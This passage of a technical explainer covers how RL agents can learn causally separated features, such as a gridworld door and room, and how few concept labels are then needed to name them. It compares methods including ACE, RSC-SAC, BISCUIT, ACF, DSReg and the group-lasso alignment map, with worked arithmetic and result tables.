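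The number of counterexamples matters as well as their share, so the 2% figure is consistent with the door example, where 5% of frames are counterexamples and the detector can still go wrong. In the door example, 5% of 20 labels is one frame, whereas 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels.

If the cue is known, finding counterexamples takes little time. An annotator needs to look through about 200 frames to find ten that break the usual pairing of door and room, which takes about 17 minutes at five seconds per frame. Knowing to look for the room is harder, because twelve yes/no concepts form 66 pairs, and the cue may be something that isn't on the list, such as lighting.

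Armstrong and colleagues try to find the ambiguity automatically. Their method, ACE, uses unlabelled images from 50 levels with the coin moved to produce two guesses about what earns reward. In effect, one was "reach the coin" and the other "reach the right-hand end". A person looks at an example image for each guess and picks the correct guess, giving a single bit of feedback. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued both guesses at once, without the person's answer, got it in 65.42%.

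One bit is very little supervision, and the same idea could help with the door, since an annotator could choose between two detectors by labelling one frame on which they disagree. But ACE is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. ACE also needs unlabelled data in which the correlation is already broken. More frames from the competent gridworld policy would include some with the door open and the agent on the left, but none with the door shut and the agent on the right.

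### Perturbing states during training

Ding and colleagues create the missing combinations artificially. Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, picks one variable in a recorded state and replaces its value with the value from another state. It chooses the donor that differs most in that variable and least in the others, by maximizing

(difference in the chosen variable)² / (total squared difference in the other variables)

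Suppose a gridworld state has the door shut (0) and the agent in column 2, and the algorithm picks the door as the feature to change. One possible donor state has the door open (1) and the agent in column 5, which gives a score of 1/9. Another has the door open and the agent in column 7, which gives 1/25. The algorithm takes the door value from the first donor and creates a state with the door open and the agent in column 2, which it can do even if no recorded frame shows that combination. A learned model then predicts the next state and reward, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and generated data.

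They tested this on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, each with a correlation that holds in training but breaks in the shifted test. The table shows three tasks and the average over all eight. A reward of 1.00 equals the reward that SAC, the ordinary algorithm they started from, earns when the correlation holds.

| Task | SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|
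| Driving, brightness and traffic | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Stacking | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Opening a door | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Average of all eight | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These are large improvements for a small loss on the original tasks. On average, none of the six other methods did better than plain SAC in the shifted tests. Several of them train the agent to withstand small disturbances around each state, which don't include changes like heavy traffic at night.

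The method learns more slowly than SAC. Swapping values can also break real causal links along with spurious ones. In the gridworld, for example, a swap could produce a state in which the door is open but the key is still on the floor. Performance was good when the algorithm altered between 20% and 70% of the data but fell sharply above 80%.

A bigger obstacle for grounding is that Ding and colleagues tested the algorithm only on states with a few meaningful variables. The method needs a variable for a door before it can swap the door's value. An agent that learns from images may not have such a variable, and swapping one pixel between two images wouldn't open a door.

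### Intervening in the environment

The agent can also produce the missing combinations itself. Volodin and colleagues reward it for actions that could prove its current model wrong. If the model holds that feature A raises feature B, one version of the method gives a reward of A − B, which is highest when A is present and B is absent. To test a supposed link from "agent in the right-hand room" to "door open", the agent would get the highest reward by walking through the door and closing it behind itself. This produces the frames that the competent policy never visits.

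On the two maps where keys were correlated with food, a random policy and one trained on the ordinary reward almost never led to the correct model. The intervention methods found it more often because their agents learned to use up the key on a chest and then eat without one. A simpler version, which rewards the agent whenever its model predicts badly, did best on the smaller problem. The versions that target a particular feature or link must first pick the right one, and they stopped finding good policies as the number of features grew.

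Intervening could also reduce the number of labels needed. If it lowers the agreement between door and room to 50%, the probability that 20 labels contain no counterexample falls from 36% to about one in a million. Getting this probability below 5% would then take only five labels, which lower it to 3%, instead of 59.

Volodin and colleagues' method needs a lot of experience. They ran up to 8,000 episodes on one map and 50,000 on the other, which is reasonable in a simulator but not on a robot that has to open a real door each time. Even then, not every run found the correct model. They also computed the features from each observation with a hand-written function, so their agent never had to learn from pixels that the key and the food are separate things. An agent that sees only the image would have to learn those features first, which is the aim of causal representation learning.

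## How can an agent learn causally structured features without labels?

Causal representation learning methods are designed to recover causal variables from images without concept labels, usually with the help of a record of the agent's actions. Collecting this record takes no extra work, because the agent's program chooses the actions.

### Hidden variables behind the picture

The theory starts from a structural causal model. Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, define this as a set of variables, each of which follows from its direct causes and some noise of its own:

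z_i = f_i(direct causes of z_i, ε_i)

In the gridworld, one such rule gives the door's next state from its current state, the agent's position and direction, whether the agent holds the key, and the action. The mixing function g turns the causal variables z into an image x = g(z). The encoder has to undo g well enough that each latent variable corresponds to a single causal variable.

An intervention replaces one of the rules. A hard intervention holds a variable at a constant value, for example by wedging the door open. A soft intervention changes the rule, but the variable can still depend on some of its causes. For example, a worn lock might make the toggle action fail half the time.

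No encoder can undo g if two different states produce the same image, as happens when the door is out of view. In *I Act Therefore I Am*, Liu, Huang and Shi (2026) removed more and more of the observation in simulated systems, and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) fell from 0.96 to 0.53. The MCC pairs each learned variable with a different true one and averages the correlations within the pairs, so a perfect score is 1.

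### Why watching is not enough

The rotated encoder in the first section shows that Gaussian variables can be mixed without changing their distribution. Most quantities in the world aren't Gaussian, but in general non-Gaussian variables have the same problem.

Suppose the position of a ball and the brightness of the room vary independently. We can stretch each variable until it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, then undo the stretching. The new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one, but each new variable mixes position with brightness. A decoder that first reverses these steps will draw the same images. We could detect this mixing if g were linear and the variables were non-Gaussian, because the stretching would no longer be allowed, but a program that draws pictures is not linear.

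Passive observation may not reveal the causal relations between variables, even when the variables are known. In *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with labels on scenes of falling dominoes, then tried to work out which variables influence which. Their method recovered the true causal graph when they added 1,800 records of interventions, but it could not find the direction of six links when they added 1,800 passive observations instead. The test was small, with three random seeds, but more passive data of the same sort would probably not help, because different graphs can predict the same observations.

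### What counts as recovering a variable

No method without labels can be expected to return "door open = 1" as its fourth variable, because nothing in the images determines the numbering or the units. The usual target is therefore identifiability up to order and element-wise transformation. Any model that fits the data equally well must have latent variables of the form

ẑ_i = r_i(z_π(i))

where π reorders the variables and each r_i is an invertible function of one variable. The table compares this with a weaker and a stronger guarantee, using D for the door and H for the agent's half of the grid.

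| Guarantee | Form of the learned variables | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | ẑ = Az, with A invertible | (D + H)/√2 |
| Order and element-wise transformation | ẑ_i = r_i(z_π(i)) | The agent's column, reversed or cubed |
| Order and sign | ẑ_i = ±z_π(i) | D or −D |

A network's latent vector can retain nearly all the information about the true state even when its individual dimensions don't match the true state variables. In one visual control environment, Liu and colleagues could decode the true state from an existing model's latent vector with an R² of 0.989, but the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the latent dimensions and the true variables was only 0.485.

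### BISCUIT and the unknown switches

In 2023, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, in *BISCUIT*, showed how actions can rule out the mixtures. They assume that an action either touches a variable or doesn't. Each variable has a hidden switch I_i, which is 1 when the action touches it and 0 otherwise, and it follows one rule when the switch is on and another when it is off:

p(z_t | z_(t−1), a_t) = Π p(z_(t,i) | z_(t−1), I_(t,i))

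The switch can depend on both the action a_t and the previous state. For example, toggling affects the door only if the agent is facing it. The learner has no labels showing which action affects which variable.

We can see why this helps by comparing two variables, whose means are 0 normally and 1 after a touch, with their 45-degree mixtures.

| The action touches | Mean of z₁ | Mean of z₂ | Mean of (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | Mean of (z₁ − z₂)/√2 |
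|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| z₂ only | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Each mixture of the true variables z₁ and z₂ has three means, one more than either variable has alone. A model with one on-off switch per variable can't reproduce three means, so it fits the data only if it represents z₁ and z₂ separately.

With more variables, the effect of the touch must also be varied enough. Lippe and colleagues subtract the log-likelihood of a value of z_i without a touch from its log-likelihood with one. If a touch moves the mean of a Gaussian from 0 to 1 and leaves its variance at 1, this difference is z_i − 1/2, which is a straight line. Their proof requires the difference either to be curved, as it is when the touch also changes the variance, or to depend on the previous state differently for each variable. Colliding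 objects usually meet the second condition, because the effect of a push depends on each object's speed and position.

### How few actions are enough?

In addition, no variable's switch may be computable from another's. This rules out two variables that actions only touch together, and a variable that no action touches, since its switch is always 0.

Suppose a room has a lamp, a fan and a door, and the agent can wait or press one of two buttons. A 1 means the action affects the object.

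| Action | Lamp | Fan | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Button 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No two column patterns are equal or opposite, and none is constant, so three actions are enough for three variables even though no button moves only the door. In general, m actions allow 2^m patterns. Removing the two constant patterns and counting each opposite pair once leaves 2^(m−1) − 1 usable patterns, which is three for three actions, seven for four and fifteen for five. For n variables, the minimum is ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions, where the brackets mean rounding down.

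This count is much lower than the counts in results that don't assume on-off switches. Liu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for actions that can change each variable's rule in many ways, but it requires 2n + 1 actions with sufficiently different effects.

| Variables | On-off switches | General effects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 9 | 5 | 19 |
| 18 | 6 | 37 |

These are minimums for a guarantee that assumes unlimited data, and learners with limited data benefit from more variety. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, MCC rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with fifty.

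*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that the number of interventions needed can also grow only with the logarithm of the number of variables, and it bounds the error from a finite sample. The proof covers only linear mixing and linear causal relations, and it places a stricter condition on the interventions. For any two variables, some intervention must change the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. The two buttons above don't meet this condition, because neither moves the lamp without the door. If each intervention changes only one variable, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of variables.

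The gridworld doesn't quite meet BISCUIT's assumptions. The patterns have to be distinct in every state, but when the agent is far from the door, no action affects the door. The learner might still succeed by using the frames in which the agent is close enough to affect it, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

### Results on three datasets

The BISCUIT algorithm trains an encoder and a decoder together with a small model of how each latent variable changes. For each latent variable, one network estimates the switch from the action and the previous latent vector, and another uses the switch to predict the variable's next value. Early in training, a switch can take any value between off and on, and training gradually pushes it towards one or the other. The engineer doesn't need to know the number of causal variables in advance, since spare latent variables should end up holding no information.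 For complicated images, Lippe and colleagues first train an ordinary autoencoder and then learn an invertible map from its features to the causal variables.

In the simplest dataset used to test BISCUIT, the colours of tiles in a 32×32 image encode a mixture of six or nine hidden variables. A robot arm touches the tiles, and the learner gets only the arm's location as the action. BISCUIT recovered the variables accurately with only the minimum of four or five sets of interactions, and its learned switches matched the true ones with an F1 score of 98%. The test data sampled every variable independently, so a latent variable could not score well by tracking a different variable that was correlated with the true one.

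The second dataset shows a three-fingered robot handling a cube. The average R² between each causal variable and its matched latent variable was 0.97, against at most 0.32 for three earlier methods. This gap exaggerates the advantage, because the earlier methods failed to reconstruct the robot and the cube, and Lippe and colleagues say more tuning might have helped those methods. Collisions with the cube are also not strictly on-off events, since they depend on the fingers' speed and direction. The learned switches matched them with an F1 score of only 50%, often because a switch turned on a frame early.

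The third is a simulated kitchen with 18 causal variables, such as whether the microwave is on. The earlier methods reconstructed most of the image here, so the comparison is fairer. BISCUIT scored 0.96, and the best earlier method scored 0.63. Swapping latent variables between two images also produced a picture of a raw egg on a burning stove, a combination that never occurs in the simulator because the egg cooks instantly.

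BISCUIT did not separate the egg from the plate. Lippe and colleagues suggest this is because the two can't occupy the same place and the agent can pick up only one at a time. While the agent holds the egg, no action can pick up the plate, a gap similar to that of the distant door in the gridworld. The data also came from random valid actions, and a competent agent with a fixed routine would produce far fewer distinct patterns.

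CITRIS, an earlier method from the same group, requires the engineer to record which variable each intervention targets. This is a form of labelling, though it takes less work than annotating whole states. A later version, iCITRIS, also handles effects within a single time step, which BISCUIT assumes do not occur.

### Comparing an action with doing nothing

*From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) uses a different comparison. Its method, Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), estimates how much more likely each outcome is after a real action than after waiting, so it requires an action that does nothing.

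They explain the idea with a desk lamp that has one switch for power and another for colour. Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm light. If the agent waits, the lamp has a 0.02 probability of turning on and a 0.02 probability of changing colour. Pressing the power switch raises the first probability to 0.98 and doesn't change the second. Pressing the switch therefore makes the outcome "on and warm" (0.98 × 0.98)/(0.02 × 0.98) = 49 times as likely as waiting does. For "on and cold", the ratio is (0.98 × 0.02)/(0.02 × 0.02), which is also 49. The colour probabilities cancel, so the ratio depends only on the power.

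The mixing function cancels in the same way, so the agent can estimate the ratio from images by learning to distinguish the results of different actions. If each action changes one variable at a time and the learned solution is equally sparse, the variables are identifiable up to order and element-wise transformation. For each variable, there only needs to be one situation in which an action affects it. This condition fits the gridworld's door better than BISCUIT's requirement does.

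ACF did better than the earlier methods in a taxi game, a grid of four rooms and DoorKey, the gridworld used here. But its DoorKey result is modest, with an average R² of 0.57 between matched variables and an average of 0.25 for each variable's highest R² with any other latent variable. One reason is that ACF did not identify the door's vertical coordinate, because the door's position is fixed during each episode and no action can reveal it. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues argue that the agent needs to perceive that position to plan but doesn't need a separate variable for it. However, people do need a separate variable if they want to ask the agent where the door is.

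The comparison with waiting may also contribute less than the theory suggests. When it was removed from the training objective, the DoorKey score was still 0.51. The standard deviations across five runs were 0.04 with the comparison and 0.08 without it, so the difference in scores could be partly chance.

### Guarantees for predictive models

Many recent world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the next latent vector instead of the next image. Their training doesn't normally separate the variables. Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the action can alter both the predicted mean and uncertainty of each latent variable. A second term in the objective keeps the latent vector from discarding information. In four visual environments, including two rooms and a robot arm, their model had a higher MCC than two ordinary JEPAs.

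They also trained on recordings of three real robots and tested on two others. Predictions twenty steps ahead still had an R² above 0.90. This is encouraging evidence that the learned rules transfer, but R² here measures how well predicted latent vectors match encoded ones, so it doesn't show that each variable means something a person could name.

Changes in how the environment works can help an agent learn these features, as can its own actions. *TRACE* (2026) used five versions of the cart-and-pole task, altering one causal link at a time, and recovered the cart's position and the pole's angle from pixels with an MCC of 0.97. It did not score the velocities, which a single frame doesn't show.

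*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser separation, dividing a pretrained world model's latent vector into four groups according to whether the agent can control the content and whether the content helps predict reward. This kept most of the effect of a background change out of the reward-relevant groups. But it would put the gridworld's key and door in the same group, because the agent controls both and neither is needed to predict the current reward.

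### DSReg and the pixels each variable affects

Zheng and colleagues separate the variables without using actions. They start from a JEPA called LeJEPA, which under certain conditions recovers the variables up to a rotation. DSReg, their method for undoing that rotation, examines which parts of the image each latent variable affects.

Suppose the door affects one pixel and the agent's position affects two others. With separate variables, there are three links between variables and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, both variables affect all three pixels, which makes six links. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links, in four steps:

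1. Train the JEPA, rescale its latent variables so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and freeze it.
2. Pick a set of reference frames.
3. Around each one, use similar frames to estimate how strongly each pixel responds to each latent variable.
4. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute strengths.

The last step sums the strengths of the links instead of counting them because a count is hard to optimise. In the example, if each of the separate variables' links has strength 1, their sum is 3, and the sum for the rotated variables is 6 × 0.71 = 4.24, so minimising either the count or the sum selects the separate variables.

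The main condition is that no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels. The sets can overlap, so DSReg can still tell the room's lighting from the door if the lighting affects every pixel and the door only a few. The proof also assumes that the effects of different variables don't cancel out. Under these conditions, the variables can be recovered up to order and sign.

On encoders trained from pixels, DSReg matched the best rotation Zheng and colleagues could find using the true labels. Three standard rotation methods, which use only the latent values, left the variables almost as mixed as before. When two variables affected the same pixels, DSReg could separate the pair from all the other variables but could not separate the two from each other.

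That exception matters for the gridworld. The agent can stand in any free cell, so over a whole dataset its row and column affect the same pixels. Summing the image's pixels by row and by column first might solve this, since the row totals would depend only on the agent's row. Actions could also help, because a step forward changes the row or the column but not both. Zheng and colleagues mention interventions that are easy to perform as a possible remedy but haven't tested them. All their experiments use simulated or rendered scenes. The LeJEPA guarantee also assumes a steady Gaussian process, which an agent heading for a goal may not produce.

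### Disentangled and object-based features

Researchers often call any representation with one factor per variable "disentangled". Many methods for learning such representations look for statistically independent factors. This works badly when the true variables are correlated, as the door and the agent's room are under a competent policy. If two variables have equal variance, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, however strongly correlated the variables are. A method that selects for uncorrelated features would therefore learn the sum and difference rather than the door and the room.

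Object-based methods give each object its own block of latent variables. In the gridworld, the agent, the key and the door would each get one. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) points out that the known guarantees for this approach identify only an object's block as a whole, so the variables within it can stay mixed. For example, the agent's block might combine its direction with its position, and reading "facing right" from the block would still require a probe.

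| Features | What they separate | What can stay mixed | Can the true variables depend on each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangled by independence | Independent factors | Factors that vary together | No |
| Object-based | Objects | Properties of the same object | Yes |
| ACF | Variables that actions change one at a time | Variables that no action changes | Yes |
| BISCUIT | Variables with distinct switch patterns | Variables that actions always touch together | Yes, from one time step to the next |
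| DSReg | Variables that affect different pixels | Variables that affect the same pixels | Not under its current guarantee |

The last column is probably the most important for grounding. Concepts that people care about are often correlated because one causes another. In the taxi game, for example, a passenger changes position only when riding in the taxi, so the two positions can never be fully independent. ACF still separated them better than the earlier methods did.

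### Separate variables without names

Even a perfect result does not show which variable corresponds to which word. Twelve causal variables can be matched to twelve words in 12! = 479,001,600 ways, and the guarantee does not determine which is right. The variables' values are also arbitrary, so a latent variable can correctly represent a door by equaling −0.8 when the door is open and 2.1 when it is shut.

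The agent's actions offer some clues about what each latent variable represents. If one changes only when the agent uses "toggle", a person can reasonably guess that it represents the door. Lippe and colleagues suggest a more systematic method, which uses a few examples labelled with the variable that the action affected to work out which of BISCUIT's latent variables represents which causal variable. These labels don't show what the values mean, so someone still has to check whether −0.8 stands for "open" or "shut".

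## How many labels are needed once the features are causally structured?

Once each concept has its own latent variable, a learner has far less to infer from labels than a network that learns from pixels. For a yes/no concept, it only has to choose one of the twelve variables, a threshold, and which side of the threshold means "yes".

### The door and the room, continued

In the earlier example, the door's condition and the agent's room agree in 95% of frames, so an image network can fit the labels by using the room and memorizing the exceptions. A rule limited to one variable cannot memorize exceptions. Suppose z₄ represents the door, z₇ represents the agent's room, and an annotator has labelled three frames.

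| Agent's room | z₄ | z₇ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2.1 | 0.3 | Shut |
| Right | −0.8 | 1.5 | Open |
| Left | −0.8 | 0.3 | Open |

Either variable fits the first two frames. But z₇ is 0.3 in both the first and third frames, and their labels differ, so no function of z₇ can fit all three. If the labels are correct, this one counterexample is enough to select the other variable.

The correlation still raises the number of labels needed, because the annotator has to come across a counterexample. One is enough here, but a 95% chance of finding one still takes 59 random labels, which contain about three counterexamples on average.

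Labelling mistakes increase the number of labels needed. If the annotator gets 5% of labels wrong at random, a single counterexample points to the wrong variable 5% of the time. Frames in which the door and the room agree can't help, since a wrong label there contradicts both variables equally. A majority vote among three counterexamples is right 99.3% of the time, but the annotator has to label 124 randomly chosen frames to have a 95% chance of finding three.

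The example also makes the problem too easy, because an encoder would more likely have a variable for the agent's column, with "right-hand room" as a threshold on it. Many counterexamples come from the moment just after the agent opens the door, when it stands in the column next to the wall. Moving the threshold one column to the left then fits the labels as well as the door's state does. To rule out that threshold, the annotator also needs a frame with the door shut and the agent in that column or further right.

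Separate variables make such frames easier to find. An engineer can plot z₄ against z₇ for thousands of unlabelled frames, see which combinations are rare, and request a label for a frame with one of them. One well-chosen label can then replace 59 random ones. Neither this method nor LICORICE's vote can find a combination that the policy never produces.

### The alignment map

Fokkema and colleagues call the link between learned variables and concepts the alignment map. With d learned variables M and d concepts C, it has the form

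C_i = T_i(M_π(i)) + noise

where π picks the variable for concept i and T_i converts its values. For the door, π picks z₄, and T could be the straight line (2.1 − z₄)/2.9, which equals 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut. If π were known, fitting each T would be an ordinary regression with one input. The harder part is learning π without performing interventions.

T can be a curve as well as a straight line. The engineer can turn each value into p numbers, such as the pieces of a spline, and let T be a weighted sum of them. Setting p to 1 gives a line, and a larger p allows more complicated curves but adds more weights to estimate.

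### Choosing a variable with the group lasso

For each concept, the method fits a regression on all the variables at once and penalizes it for using many of them. It minimizes

(1/n) Σ (C_i − Σ_j φ(M_j)·β_j)² + λ√p Σ_j ‖β_j‖

The first sum runs over the n labelled frames, φ(M_j) holds the p numbers computed from variable j, and β_j holds their weights. The length ‖β_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The group lasso penalty applies to the length of each group of weights, so it tends to remove whole variables instead of single weights. With p = 1, it becomes the penalty on absolute values that McGrath and colleagues used in their chess probes.

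The effect is easiest to see with linear functions and uncorrelated variables, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each variable's weight is then its covariance with the concept, moved towards 0 by λ/2 and stopping at 0. If λ is 0.4, a variable with a covariance of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.7, and one with a covariance of 0.1 gets a weight of exactly 0. The shrinkage that removes the second variable also makes the first variable's weight too small.

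A second version replaces the p numbers with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two values of a variable are. This version can fit almost any smooth curve, and it also works when a learned "variable" is a block of several numbers. Its guarantee is weaker because the proof shows only that the chance of a correct matching approaches 1 as the number of labels grows without limit. It doesn't give the number of labels needed for any particular accuracy.

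### Matching all the words at once

Choosing the largest weight separately for each concept can match two concepts to the same variable. In this invented example, the entries are the lengths ‖β_j‖.

| Concept | z₄ | z₇ | z₉ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Agent in right-hand room | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Key on the floor | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 |

Both the door and the room have their largest entry under z₇, so the final step finds the one-to-one matching with the largest total. Matching the door to z₄, the room to z₇ and the key to z₉ gives a total of 2.00, while swapping z₄ and z₇ gives only 1.40. A standard algorithm finds the best matching in time proportional to d³, without trying every one.

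In the example, the labels for the room correct a mistake about the door, so an engineer who labels only the door loses this protection. The step also needs at least one labelled frame in which the door and the room differ. Without one, the two concepts have identical labels and identical rows, and the matching between them is arbitrary.

### A bound of 2,500 labels

Fokkema and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, the version with p numbers per variable finds the whole matching with probability at least 1 − δ. In their proof, the error in every β_j is at most cλ√p. If the true β_j for the correct variable is more than twice as long as this bound, its estimate is longer than the bound and the estimates for all the wrong variables are shorter.

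Using the smallest λ the theorem allows and solving for n gives

n > 256 c²σ² (p + √(8p·ln(d/δ)) + 8·ln(d/δ)) / ‖β‖²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖β‖ is the true length for the correct variable. The constant c equals 1 + 24/(7(a − 1)), where a is larger when the learned variables are less correlated.

Take ten variables, a 5% chance of failure, straight lines, σ = 0.1, a = 2 and ‖β‖ = 1. Then:

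- c = 1 + 24/7 = 4.43, so c² = 19.6
- ln(10/0.05) = 5.30, so the bracket is 1 + 6.5 + 42.4 = 49.9
- n > 256 × 19.6 × 0.01 × 49.9, or about 2,500

At five seconds a label, that is about three and a half hours of work. The next table changes one setting at a time.

| Setting | Labels required by the bound |
|---|---|
| As above | 2,500 |
| Six numbers per variable instead of one | 3,200 |
| 100 variables instead of 10 | 3,500 |
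| Noise of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 10,000 |

The slow growth with the number of variables is the most useful part of the result, because an engineer can let the encoder learn many more variables without needing many more labels. Fokkema and colleagues also found in their simulations that the number of variables made almost no difference.

However, the figure is far too cautious as an estimate of how many labels are needed. With σ = 0.1 and ‖β‖ = 1, the correct variable already explains 99% of the concept's variation, so identifying it should take far fewer than 2,500 labels. The theorem also assumes fully separated variables with correlations of at most 1/28 when a = 2. In a sample of this size, even independent variables would usually have at least one correlation above that limit by chance.

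### Twenty labels or a thousand

The experiments use three datasets. In the first two, a random neural network turns ten hidden causal variables into 20 observed numbers. The variables depend on actions in the action-sparsity data and on earlier values of the variables in the temporal-sparsity data. The third dataset contains rendered images of 3D objects, with seven causal variables such as object position, object colour and spotlight direction.

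Fokkema and colleagues trained encoders on large datasets without concept labels, then froze the encoders. DMS-VAE looks for variables with few links to the actions or to each other. iVAE uses the same side information without trying to keep the links few, and TCVAE looks for statistically independent factors. For the images they used iVAE and a version of CITRIS, which needs a record of what each intervention targets. The permutation error in the table is the share of variables matched to the wrong concept when using straight lines.

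| Data and encoder | 5 labels | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action, DMS-VAE | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Action, iVAE | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Temporal, DMS-VAE | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Temporal, TCVAE | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Images, CITRIS | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
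| Images, iVAE | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On the action-sparsity data, with 20 labels, the matching method gets every variable right using DMS-VAE's features but 41% wrong using iVAE's. The labels and the matching method are the same, so the difference comes from the encoder. With TCVAE's features, the method still gets about two variables in ten wrong after 10,000 labels.

The encoders rank differently on the images. CITRIS is ahead with five labels, iVAE is slightly ahead with 20, and both are almost perfect with 100. For the images, iVAE also received the record of intervention targets, which may be why it did so much better there. An engineer therefore can't predict how many labels an encoder will need from its name alone.

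Twenty labels can be enough, even though the bound requires thousands, because a wrong variable rarely correlates with a concept nearly as strongly as the right one does. With DMS-VAE's features on the action-sparsity data, the matched variables predict their concepts with an R² of about 0.79, or a correlation of 0.89. In a sample of 20, the correlation between two unrelated variables has a standard deviation of only about 0.23. If the unexplained variation behaved like the theorem's noise, the bound would require about 67,000 labels in the same situation.

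With iVAE's features on the same data, 10,000 labels are enough to match every variable correctly, but small neural networks trained to convert the values reach an R² of only 0.31. Converting the values also takes more labels than matching. With DMS-VAE's features and five labels, three quarters of the matches are correct, but the straight-line fits have an average R² of −0.29, which is worse than guessing the mean. With 20 labels, R² rises to 0.72, close to the best these features allow.

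Fitting curves takes more labels than fitting lines. With ten labels on DMS-VAE's action features, splines get 28% of the matches wrong and lines get 3% wrong. On the CITRIS image features, splines give better values once there are 1,000 labels, with an R² of 0.60 against 0.49 for lines. Fokkema and colleagues tried choosing the variables with lines and then fitting curves, but they used only a fifth of the labels for the first step. With 100 image labels, this version got 25% of the matches wrong, about the same as lines alone with 20 labels. Using all the labels for both steps would probably work better.

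These counts leave out some of the supervision the method needs. Fokkema and colleagues tried eight values of λ and reported the best one for each number of labels, but an engineer would need extra labels to make that choice. For the images, they grouped the 32 latent numbers by training networks to predict the true causal variables, and the counts apparently don't include the true values used for that. The image encoders also learned from 250,000 frames, each with a record of which variables had been disturbed. In the gridworld, an engineer would have such a record only if the environment supplied it.

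### Neural networks and plain correlation as alternatives

One simpler matching method trains a small neural network on each latent variable to predict all the concepts, then matches variables to concepts by R². Another matches them by Pearson correlation. Each cell shows the permutation error with 20 labels, then with 100.

| Data and encoder | Group lasso, lines | Neural networks | Correlation |
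|---|---|---|---|
| Action, DMS-VAE | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Action, iVAE | 0.41, 0.20 | 0.53, 0.38 | 0.39, 0.35 |
| Temporal, DMS-VAE | 0.20, 0.07 | 0.48, 0.46 | 0.23, 0.20 |
| Temporal, TCVAE | 0.36, 0.26 | 0.65, 0.33 | 0.30, 0.36 |
| Images, CITRIS | 0.27, 0.01 | 0.11, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.30 |
| Images, iVAE | 0.24, 0.00 | 0.29, 0.00 | 0.26, 0.24 |

In Fokkema and colleagues' own results, neural networks sometimes beat every version of their estimator, although they write that some version is always the best or tied for the best. On the images, the networks with CITRIS features had the lowest error of any method with 10 or 20 labels. Neural networks also did best with five labels on DMS-VAE's action features, at 0.18 against 0.25, and usually gave the most accurate values when labels were plentiful. They took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing time, but that matters little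 if the annotator's time is the scarce resource.

The group lasso is most worth using when the features are somewhat mixed. On iVAE's action features with 1,000 labels, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the neural networks and 0.16 for correlation. The group lasso regresses on all the variables at once, so it can identify the right variable when several carry some of the same information, while the other two methods evaluate each variable separately. With only 20 labels, correlation does about as well except on the CITRIS images, and it takes one line of code. Correlation is also at a disadvantage on the images because it first adds up all the latent numbers in a block.

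### Causal features against raw observations

In a second set of experiments, Fokkema and colleagues turned every concept into a yes/no question by splitting its range in half. They compared their method with three concept bottleneck models, which had the same encoder architecture but learned the concepts directly from the observations, without training on unlabelled data. The table gives concept accuracy for lines and for HardCBM, the bottleneck model that passes on only yes or no.

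| Data and method | 20 labels | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, CITRIS features | 81% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Images, HardCBM | 60% | 65% | 74% | 83% |
| Temporal, DMS-VAE features | 69% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Temporal, HardCBM | 64% | 72% | 86% | 92% |

On the images, 20 labels on causal features give almost the same accuracy as 10,000 labels on pixels. On the temporal data, the advantage is small and disappears before 1,000 labels. The frozen encoder has lost information that more labels cannot restore, while the bottleneck model's encoder can keep improving.

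The image result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from causal structure. The CITRIS encoder had learned from 250,000 frames, while the bottleneck models saw only the labelled ones. An ordinary encoder trained on the same frames might also need few labels. A fair test would train an ordinary linear probe on that encoder's features, using the same 20 labels.

Leakage follows a similar pattern. One score measures how much each learned concept reveals about the others, and lower is better. With 10,000 image labels, splines on CITRIS features score 0.09 and HardCBM scores 0.16. On the action-sparsity data, DMS-VAE's features score 0.12 and HardCBM scores 0.06.

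### When the correlation changes

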